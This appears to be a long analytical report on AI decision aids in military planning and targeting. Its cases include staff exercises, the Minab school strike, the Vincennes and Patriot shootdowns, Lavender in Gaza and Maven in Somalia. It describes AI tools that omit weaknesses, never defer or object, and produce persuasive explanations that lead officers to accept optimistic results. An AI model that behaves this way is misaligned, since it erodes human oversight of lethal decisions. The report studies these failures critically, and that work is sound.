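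Bell found the tools useful for other staff work. The brigade could issue a warning order, which gives subordinate units early notice of a mission, less than half an hour after receiving orders from division. By Bell's account, the battalions had their defences ready 72 hours early, which left time to rehearse and add obstacles. The staff also had more time for wargaming, the step that many divisions skip. Over ten days, the intelligence section used AI to process more than 25,000 reports, or about 100 an hour.

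These are a commander's impressions after one exercise. Bell compared the brigade with its own usual practice, not with a similar unit that planned without AI, and did not say how many of the 25,000 reports the software misread. Bell also told DefenseScoop that soldiers "still have to be able to fight without it".

### Whether the results conflict

The Air Force and Bell's staff used the term "course of action" for very different tasks, which may explain why Bell's judgement seems to contradict the Air Force's 97%. The Air Force tools had to combine aircraft, weapons, fuel, timing and routes, using tables that included each weapon's chance of defeating a given target. Much of this is calculation within fixed limits. Bell's staff had to place soldiers on real ground, where a ridge can hide a gun or block a radio signal. A model can learn the principles of defence from a doctrine manual, but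 it also needs details of the particular ground, which the manual does not contain.

The software may also have differed. Bell was talking about language models, and the Air Force accounts do not say how many of the DASH-3 tools used one.

COA-GPT is a closer comparison because it is a language model that drafts ground manoeuvres. In the 2024 study, however, it received unit positions as flat coordinates, along with the exits of four bridges and, in some runs, an overhead image. It received no height data, so its good score is compatible with Bell's complaint.

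Other trials support Bell's view. The staff college's agents could not produce maps, and Schroder, Raskin and colleagues had found graphics to be the main weakness of their battalion planning tool. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) lists weak spatial reasoning and calculation among Donovan's faults. But Donovan and the staff college's agents ran on GPT-4-generation models, which newer models have surpassed. A buyer should test a current model on terrain before accepting or dismissing Bell's view.

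The trials' findings are more consistent on mission analysis. The Marine students, the staff college and Bell's brigade all found it a good use for language models, but none of them checked the results against an independent list of what a good analysis should contain. MA-Bench used such a list, and most of the failures it found were omissions. Officers may find a draft useful without noticing what is missing from it.

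### Doubt, deferral and dissent in the trials

No published account describes a tool that estimated its own chance of being wrong, referred a question back to the staff or objected to a commander's guidance. The organisers may have seen such behaviour without reporting it, although COA-GPT's design allowed almost none of it.

The 2024 version had to order every friendly unit either to move and attack anything on the way or to engage a particular enemy. It could not keep a unit in reserve or report that the mission needed more forces. The template also required it to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable and suitable, but had no field for the plan's main weakness. A commander who proposed a hopeless attack would probably have received a complete set of orders and a justification for them. It would be simple to add a field for the most likely cause of failure and an option to return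 no plan.

In the Air Force's DASH-3 sprint, an operator estimated the quality of the tools' outputs. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen called some of them "about 80% solutions" and said this increased Nguyen's trust in the system. Henley does not report that the tools marked what their outputs lacked, so operators apparently had to find the gaps themselves. The account also does not show whether the operators' growing trust matched the tools' accuracy.

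Several tools offered many plans, but a long list may not include a minority option, meaning a plan that drops an assumption the others share. If ten plans all assume clear skies, cloud could make them all fail. A minority option could, for example, use a radar-guided weapon in case the weather turns.

Of these trials, the staff college wargame came closest to showing an AI disagree with the staff. In one turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The AI umpire ruled that the battalion kept 75% of its combat power and the enemy 40%, which the staff thought too optimistic. When the officers asked for its reasoning, the umpire cited the battalion's air and artillery support. The officers realised they had assumed, without saying so, that this support would have little effect.

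They then reran the turn. The battalion's combat power fell to 65% with weak artillery, 70% with weak close air support and 55% with both. Weist and colleagues conclude that the agent's original logic was sound. The reruns show that the agent took artillery and close air support into account, but not that 75% was the right answer, because the same agent produced all the figures. A convincing explanation persuaded the staff to accept a result that had seemed unrealistic, although they had rejected the agent's earlier results because those seemed unrealistic.

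The exchange was still valuable because it exposed a hidden assumption that the officers could debate. But the agent explained itself only when they asked, and its explanation made the plan look better than they had feared. No tool in the trials raised an objection, though commanders need objections most when their staff is too optimistic.

The trials also offered few chances to see whether officers would catch a tool's mistake. No account mentions organisers planting errors. Donovan's failure to allow for limited resources was an accident, so the researchers could describe the team's reaction but not calculate how often officers miss such faults.

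Another limit appeared in the policy exercise about the Chinese cyberattack, when the students left Taiwan out of their proposals and Donovan did not point out the omission. The lead facilitator noticed it. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent, and that no amount of prompting would help. One exercise with GPT-4o cannot establish that, and Taiwan has figured in earlier crises with China. The students may not have asked the model what they had overlooked.

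The documents also differed. In the staff college wargame, the agent's library included the data on air and artillery support that the officers had discounted. In the policy exercise, neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan. A tool that checks a plan only against the staff's own documents will miss whatever those documents omit, so the staff should also ask both the tool and someone outside the planning team what is missing from them.

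## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American officials have told reporters that the United States was responsible, but the government has not formally accepted blame or published the Pentagon's inquiry. Most of what the public knows about the American side therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously to CNN, Bloomberg, the Los Angeles Times and a few other outlets.

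### From naval compound to target list

Satellite images show that in 2013 the school and a Revolutionary Guard base shared one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which draws on CNN's reporting. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025 shows what appear to be people playing in the schoolyard, according to 袁's Xinhua article *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026). Reuters also found the school in public Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

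The Revolutionary Guard's navy used other buildings on the same block, and Just Security, an online law journal, describes them as a lawful target. The factual dispute is about the school building.

American records classed that building as a naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst recorded in a digital tool that the site had changed, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool had no link to the military's official database for developing targets, so the note never reached commanders. Officials reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the record. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth on July 24, Senator Tim Kaine asked why the school had stayed on the list for years after the analyst's warning. Kaine (2026) relies on press reports for the 2019 note, so it does not independently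 confirm it.

The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Defense Intelligence Agency, or DIA, oversees both. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, The Decoder reports, and during the campaign in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

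The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence and the separate entrance had been there for three years. A newer photograph would have helped, but comparing even the old one with an earlier image should have raised doubts.

### The warnings before the strike

Three anonymous sources told CNN that Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for targets in the last days before the war. Analysts did not have time to update every record, the sources said, so they began with "high-level" targets such as missile launchers and aircraft, which posed the most direct threat to American forces. By their account, the records for many "low-level" targets, including the Minab site, still held old information when the war began.

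Both MIDB and MARS showed that the information on Iranian targets needed updating before use, according to 袁's account of the CNN report. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. In Cohen's later CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency".

Nobody has published the warnings, and descriptions of them differ slightly. The New Arab mentions alerts embedded in the software for developing targets, while Common Dreams, a progressive news site, says that senior officials received messages. It is also unclear whether any warning named the Minab site. If an alert said that one building may now be a school, a commander could check that building at once. A commander in a hurry could more easily dismiss a notice that much of the Iranian target data is old, because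 it could apply to hundreds of sites.

Other checks might have caught the mistake. Albergotti's military sources said reviewers normally check planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can request a software comparison of satellite images if something looks odd. The sources did not know whether anyone had requested one for this strike. It is also unclear whether Central Command requested the optional vetting of the target's intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Bloomberg's sources said specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts.

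### The strike and who was responsible

The strike came in the first hours of the war, as parents were hurrying to collect their children. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that an American airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of directing an attack against a civilian object.

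Public evidence also points to the United States. ProPublica reports that Bellingcat, a group that investigates wars using public images, authenticated a video of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, striking next to the school. Photographs from Iran's state broadcaster show fragments that look like parts of a Tomahawk, but CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* notes that the fragments could have come from the base next door or elsewhere.

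President Trump told reporters on March 7, without giving evidence, that Iran had carried out the strike. Within days, officials told the press that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In July, Trump acknowledged that old intelligence or a mistake by American forces might have caused the strike but suggested that images of missile fragments might be AI-generated.

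It is less certain what the planners thought they were hitting. In March, one person familiar with the strike told reporters that the building was an approved target and had been identified as a factory. Another said there was an arms depot in the area but did not know whether the missile had missed the depot or officials had mistaken the school for it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried both accounts. Later reports consistently describe a Revolutionary Guard facility. Whether the target was misidentified or the missile missed matters because an aid that checks old records can catch the first error but cannot prevent the second.

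### How many people died

Estimates of the death toll range from just over 150 to nearly 200, with the higher figure coming from 袁. The table lists the UN and Iranian state media figures, as reported by EconoTimes, UN News (2026), The Philadelphia Inquirer and Cohen.

| Who gives the figure | When | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the UN fact-finding mission | March 2026 | More than 168 |
| UN fact-finding mission | By October 2026 | 157, including 123 children |
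| Separate UN communication, citing information received | July 2026 | At least 168 |
| Iranian state media | March 2026 | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media | By July 2026 | 168 children and 14 adults |

Sources give 168 both as the total number of deaths and as the number of children killed, so some may have repeated the figure with a different meaning. The mission's figure of 157 is probably the best estimate, because the mission is independent and the figure replaced a rougher one from its chair. Most figures in the American press are close to it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children, while *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Michigan Public, 2026) gave at least 165 in March.

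### The unpublished inquiry

The military normally assesses the damage from a strike in three phases. Analysts finished the first two within a week, and the results indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third phase, DIA usually reviews all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered that review by early July, according to Cohen's sources, who called the omission unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. An American official replied that a separate inquiry, announced in March, was meant to replace it. One of the sources said both could have been done at the same time.

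The sources also alleged a motive, that leaders at the Pentagon and Central Command did not want another unwelcome assessment. About a year earlier, a third-phase DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. Whether or not the allegation is true, staff who saw him lose his job would have had reason to keep bad news to themselves.

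A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted findings in April. Central Command has held them since. The official explained the delay by saying the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, which needed further study. In the meantime, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators. As a result, officers still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from those interviews.

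Members of Congress have repeatedly asked for the report. Kaine wanted answers by August 14, including what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target. Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date by October 26. Bloomberg reported on October 15 that senior Pentagon officials planned to wait until after the November 3 midterm elections. The findings were still unpublished on November 26, according to O'Connor.

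### The September hearing

On September 16, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). They apparently spoke at the hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission's witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university.

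None of them represented the Pentagon, Central Command or Palantir, so the hearing was unlikely to reveal what officers saw on their screens before the strike. It could still address whether human approval is an adequate safeguard. One witness, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Newsweek that operators have very little time to review the intelligence. He added that a design flaw can have outsized effects when software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations.

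### Accounts of AI's role

Early accounts attributed the strike to human error. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from a kind of human error common in wartime. Albergotti's sources agreed, saying that the compound was probably on a list the military had compiled over decades and that AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets. In their view, intelligence analysts missed the changes at the site or failed to enter them in the database.

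Maven had a larger role in later accounts. According to Bloomberg reporting relayed by EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review said that the sites Maven recommended for the first day included the school, which was still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility. They also said that some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts now took minutes.

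Both accounts could be true, because people could have left the wrong label in the database and Maven could then have put the site on a list that officers barely checked. Bloomberg's sources were probably closer to the evidence than Albergotti's sources, who spoke less than three weeks after the strike. Neither account is easy to verify without the inquiry's findings.

The organisations involved have said little about the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true in a narrow sense if the software ranked an old record as designed, but the design may still have lacked a check that the staff needed.

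Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). It is plausible that he did not know, because Anthropic could not see the military's prompts.

Central Command did not answer The New Arab's request for comment. Early in the war, Cooper had praised AI tools for helping leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Pentagon officials stress that commanders, not Maven, decide on strikes. Retired General David Petraeus also believes that a person made the final decision at Minab. What that person knew matters more here than who made the decision. Common Dreams reported that Democratic lawmakers asked Hegseth in March whether anyone had verified the target. The Pentagon has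 published no findings that answer the question.

### Did officers trust the software too much?

Automation bias would mean that officers accepted Maven's recommendation when the evidence should have made them check it. Bloomberg's sources support this, and so does the short time officers spent on the lists. But automation bias cannot explain how the school got on the target list, because people had put it there and reapproved it for years. An officer who looked up the site in MIDB without Maven would have found the same wrong label.

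Automation bias could explain why nobody caught the mistake in the final days. To find out, investigators would need to know how often officers opened the target folders behind Maven's recommendations, and how many recommendations they rejected. A low rejection rate would not prove bias if nearly all the recommendations were sound. A stronger sign would be that officers never opened a folder containing evidence against the target, much as students in the 1999 flight simulator study ignored gauges that contradicted the computer.

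A better aid would have shown the record's age beside the recommendation, for example "use of building last confirmed more than ten years ago; newer imagery not yet checked". This would have given an officer a reason to look at the December 2025 image. But the label alone would not have made the school stand out, because so many of the other low-level targets also had old records. The aid would also have needed to point out the separate entrance, the business listing or the people in the yard.

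### Was bad data the cause?

Bad data is the best-supported explanation for the strike. Satellite images show that the site had changed, and nearly every later account describes the American records as out of date. In these accounts, the strike would not have happened without the error. The military experts Albergotti cites said that the site would have been taken off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school.

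Old records alone were not enough to cause the strike, because a staff that expects them can recheck them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a neglected career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could hardly find people for such jobs. A command with too few trained analysts will struggle to check a long target list, however good its software is.

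An aid could have matched the location in the 2019 note to the target's record in MIDB, marked the record as disputed, and sent both to the analyst responsible for it. The mark would have stayed until someone settled the question, so later reviewers could not have approved the site again without seeing the objection. This would have required a link between the two systems, which had none, and an analyst with time to answer.

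Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it could have examined the imagery more closely or searched the internet. That is too optimistic. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the AI-enabled system in use recommended the school. A tool will miss evidence in public maps if nobody has connected it to them, and it will miss changes between old and new images if nobody has asked it to compare them. Searching for one school after the strike is also easier than checking thousands of sites beforehand, when an aid would flag many harmless new fences and walls. No published test shows how many false alarms such a check would produce.

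Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said that AI which simply copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error, and that militaries don't get features to prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

### Did commanders override a warning?

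If CNN's sources are right, the military's own databases indicated that the Iranian data needed checking, and commanders went ahead anyway. This is almost the reverse of automation bias, because they disregarded a computer warning. Both errors can happen in the same headquarters, since officers under pressure to produce targets may welcome software that speeds up the work and ignore an alert that would slow it down.

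This explanation rests mainly on three anonymous sources, who may have wanted to shift blame from analysts to senior commanders. But their account is specific and fits the official's remark that the failures involved several layers. The inquiry could settle much of the question by establishing where the warning appeared. If it appeared beside the recommendation, someone chose to ignore it. If it was visible only in MIDB or MARS, officers working in Maven might never have seen it, and the fault would lie partly in the design.

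A better aid would have held the target until a named person answered the warning. The analysts' decision to update missile launchers first was sensible, because launchers can move and fire. The mistake was to leave the unchecked low-level sites on the first day's list. Delaying a strike on a building usually has little military downside because the building will still be there later. The military could have struck the base next door without hitting the school.

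The argument against holding sites back for checking is that surprise is greatest on the first day. If the aid had held back hundreds of sites, people and equipment might have left some of them before analysts finished checking. Commanders also could not know how long the war would last. (In July, Cooper reportedly told the Pentagon that the target list was mostly exhausted.) The law requires commanders to do what is feasible to verify a target, and they could have argued that checking every site before the first strikes was not feasible. That argument is much weaker for a building with its own entrance beside a known military base, because a single recent image might have raised doubts about it.

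A commander could still override the hold, but investigators could then see who did and why, without relying on interviews months later.

### Changes to Maven since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more public information about civilian activity near targets and tightened the rules for rechecking planned targets before a strike.

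These changes address several of the reported failures. An inconsistency check could have compared the label "Revolutionary Guard facility" with a business listing for a school. But the account omits how often the new checks find real errors, how many false alarms they raise, and whether a flagged target is held until someone responds. If officers can dismiss the new flags as easily as commanders reportedly bypassed the old warnings, the changes will help less than they appear to.

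Maven also cannot correct the authoritative databases. This limit is sensible because an enemy could otherwise change the official record by planting false public information. But a flag raised in Maven may stay there while MIDB keeps the old label, and anyone who uses the database directly will then get the same wrong answer. The analyst's note got stuck in the same way in 2019. To prevent this, each flag would have to go automatically to the DIA analyst who maintains the record.

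## Wartime records from air defence, Gaza and Somalia

The public cannot yet compare what officers saw before the Minab strike with what their databases contained, but it can make a similar comparison for the downing of Iran Air Flight 655. The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner over the Persian Gulf on July 3, 1988, killing about 290 people. The ship had recorded its radar data, and investigators compared the tapes with the crew's testimony.

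Writers on military AI cite the case as the opposite of automation bias. For instance, Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) does not support the claim that Aegis identified the aircraft correctly.

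### What the Vincennes crew could see

Aegis tracked aircraft but did not identify their type. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the report that nobody had ever advertised that the system could. Aegis had the aircraft's correct position, speed and altitude, and the correct code from its transponder, a radio device that answers radar signals. The aircraft was climbing steadily and answering only in Mode III, which airliners use. This was consistent with an airliner but did not prove it was one, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed commercial routes.

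A crew member entered the only identification on the screen, and it was wrong. The crew first entered the contact as "unknown, assumed enemy". About three minutes after take-off, an operator reported a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. A colleague then tagged the track "F-14" on the large display that the captain used. The tag did not show where the identification came from or how doubtful it was.

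The operator had read the Mode II code on another machine, a separate indicator whose range setting did not follow the aircraft automatically. The setting still covered Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force, and the weather that day carried signals unusually far. The indicator may therefore have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. Aegis never linked a Mode II signal to the airliner. The crew relied too much on the indicator and too little on Aegis, so neither "automation bias" nor "algorithm aversion" describes the whole failure.

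The worst error concerned altitude. Shortly before the captain fired, a crew member began calling out that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. The tapes show it climbing past 12,000 feet. The large display could not show altitude in real time, but smaller readouts at individual consoles did. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had one directly in front of him but did not check it. He later testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. A Navy medical team suggested that the crew member who made the calls expected an attack and unconsciously rejected information that contradicted that expectation.

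One officer did object, because he had noticed the aircraft slowly climbing. He jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial air. Captain Will Rogers, who was also fighting Iranian gunboats, raised a hand in acknowledgement. The report does not mention the officer telling Rogers about the climb.

The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the frigate's commander judged that the aircraft was an airliner but did not pass on his view because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture. He was relying on the system's reputation and the Vincennes crew was ignoring its data.

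Senior officers disagreed about whether the correct data would have prevented the shootdown. The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source. General George Crist of Central Command thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe considered this unlikely, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching from a military airfield and ignoring warnings, and Rogers had only minutes to decide. The tapes do not show what Rogers and his closest advisers did at their consoles, so the question cannot be settled from them.

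Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing on the large display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Pentagon said it would modify the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them and can fire at them automatically. On March 23, 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On April 2, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, the pilot of a U.S. Navy F/A-18, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

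A British board of inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado did not answer the battery's transponder query, probably because its own equipment had failed. The battery also lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

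In both the Vincennes and Tornado cases, the crews acted on a definite label even though the evidence was uncertain. Public accounts of the Tornado case describe a missile classification but no estimate of how likely it was to be wrong. An officer on the Vincennes could have disproved the reported descent by glancing at a console, but the Patriot crew had little besides the software's classification and an unanswered query. Telling the Patriot crew to be more sceptical would have helped only if someone had also given them a second source.

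Every missile alarm was doubtful because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missile attacks during the campaign. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile alarms would be wrong. A crew that saw only the label could not have known this. But Patriot batteries engaged all nine real missiles, and crews who distrusted every alarm might have let some of them through.

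White's death also shows that over-reliance can begin before any recommendation appears. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre recounts that an officer ordered the launchers made ready without intending to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers released the missiles. The crew had earlier chosen a mode that did not require them to approve a recommendation, so they did not accept a wrong one at that moment.

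### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

In the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, the Israeli military has used two targeting aids on a much larger scale. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Trabucco and Larsen describe Gospel as combining data from drones, satellites and other sensors, and Lavender as searching for patterns in behaviour.

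Much of the public detail comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who cited anonymous Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine*. Gospel drew attention in 2023 for its speed. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, had said it produced 100 targets a day, whereas the military had previously produced 50 a year. In April 2024, six officers told Abraham that Lavender had at one stage marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The military had approved its use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% of them correct. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

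If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong there. But if an analyst in the sample check confirmed a name using the same phone data that Lavender had used, the check would miss any mistake in that data. The reported 20-second review could reveal that the software had mistaken a woman for a male militant, but not that a man had inherited a militant's phone.

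Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it takes 18,500.

The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying it used no AI system that identified terrorists or predicted who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot check either account because the military has not published the database, the sample or records of the reviews. The denial would also still be consistent with a database that ranks people, if the military does not regard ranking as identification.

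Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* report, think the early claim about seconds of review was probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels human commanders accepted. Their footnote relies on one newspaper article, so it does not settle the dispute over review times. Both explanations could also be true. One of Abraham's sources said the number of names depended on where officers set the threshold, and a lower threshold produces more names, which leaves less time to review each one.

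### How a confidence score becomes policy

A score puts someone on a target list only after a person chooses a cut-off. Suppose a well-calibrated aid scores everyone in a city with 1,000 combatants. Of the 200 people who score 90 or above, 95% are combatants, as are 85% of the 300 who score 80 to 89 and 75% of the 500 who score 70 to 79.

| Cut-off | People on the list | Combatants | Civilians | Combatants missed |
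|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 200 | 190 | 10 | 810 |
| 80 | 500 | 445 | 55 | 555 |
| 70 | 1,000 | 820 | 180 | 180 |

Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 70 makes the list five times as long and puts 18 times as many civilians on it. The software and everyone's scores stay the same, so a test of the software's calibration would give the same result at all three cut-offs.

At a cut-off of 70, civilians make up 18% of the whole list but 25% of the 500 people added in the last step. A commander who asks for more targets needs the second figure, because it describes the people newly exposed to attack.

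Like the limits for deferral, each cut-off implies a weighting of harms. Commanders choose that weighting when they set the cut-off, though few would state it aloud as a ratio. If nobody reviews the list further, attacking someone who has a 90% chance of being a combatant makes sense only if killing a civilian is at most nine times as bad as sparing a combatant (90 ÷ 10). At 70%, the limit is about 2.3 times.

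A list that shows only names also hides the uncertainty in the scores. A person who scored 71 looks the same as one who scored 99, much as the "F-14" tag on the Vincennes looked as certain as any other. An aid should therefore show each person's score beside the name.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The evidence from Somalia consists of totals rather than individual decisions. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (The Intercept, 2026), Namir Shabibi, a journalist working with the monitoring group Airwars, compares American strikes there before and after Project Maven's computer-vision models arrived in December 2017. Shabibi finds no evidence that the models reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

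| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths comes from the rise in the number of strikes. Before Maven, there were about 0.39 civilian deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 come from a rise in deaths per strike to about 0.52.

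That rise is weak evidence of a change in accuracy. The proportions in the table's last row correspond to roughly 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153. If the true risk per strike had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time.

The rules had also changed before Maven arrived. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military began using private contractors more. Shabibi acknowledges that such factors contributed.

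The timing of the strikes fits the change in rules better than the arrival of Maven. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in 2017 after the designation, more than in the previous five years combined, according to Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*. It counted 47 in 2018, Maven's first full year there. Both counts work out to nearly four strikes a month. The number rose to 63 in 2019, according to *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 111 Airstrikes in Somalia*. Maven may have contributed to that rise by finding more targets, but the yearly totals cannot show whether it did.

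More attacks by armed groups could lead to more strikes with or without AI. Defense One (2019) cites an index in which terrorist activity in Somalia rose by 93% from 2016 to 2017. In September 2019, the armed group al-Shabaab attacked the airstrip at Baledogle, the base where the military had introduced Maven.

Sources differ even on the number of deaths. In early 2020, U.S. Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations, according to The Intercept (2020). Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts the total since 2007 at 91 to 167 deaths, of which the military has confirmed 5. The two periods in Shabibi's comparison add up to at least 104 deaths, more than Airwars' minimum of 91 for the whole campaign. The new analysis must therefore include reports that the older minimum leaves out, or Airwars has revised its records. Either is reasonable, but better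 local reporting could then look like an increase in deaths.

The most serious gap is that nobody outside the military knows which strikes used AI. Shabibi notes in the version of *Maven's dawn* on Airwars' site that this information is classified. The military may not always know either. Airwars reports that when it asked Central Command about a strike that killed a man named Abdul-Rahman, the command first said there was no indication that AI had played a part. The command then said it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among 85 that an official had described as AI-assisted.

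The comparison therefore does not show that Maven increased civilian deaths. But it weakens confident claims that the technology protects civilians, because deaths per strike would be unlikely to rise if accuracy had improved greatly. Palantir told Shabibi and Airwars that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians, but the published statement contains no figures. A fairer test would compare strikes with and without AI in the same months and under the same rules.

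During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, said that he and two friends who died were farm workers driving home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but a vehicle detector cannot determine whether the people inside are fighters. On Barakat's account, the fatal mistake was to treat the detection as if it had identified them as fighters.

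### From single failures to rates

A good record of one failure can prove that a kind of error happens and show how it happened. The Vincennes tapes show that trained people can misreport a number displayed on their own consoles, and that others can trust a colleague's spoken report over a readout. A designer can address these errors, for instance by putting altitude on the main display, without knowing how common they are.

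Investigations rarely show how often such errors occur, because they usually follow a disaster. If a crew ignores a wrong label and nothing happens, nobody investigates. The Vincennes report is unusual in including some data on other encounters. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times, and only two of those aircraft were commercial. But the report does not record how often crews misjudged an aircraft and then corrected themselves, so it gives no error rate for either people or machines.

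An error rate would still need a baseline for comparison. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so about 18% of these engagements hit its own side. Whether that is worse than a slower system with more human control depends on how many missiles the slower system would have missed, which is unknown. In Gaza, the reported 10% error rate for Lavender means little without the error rate of analysts who used the same intelligence but not Lavender.

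## How the required behaviour could be tested

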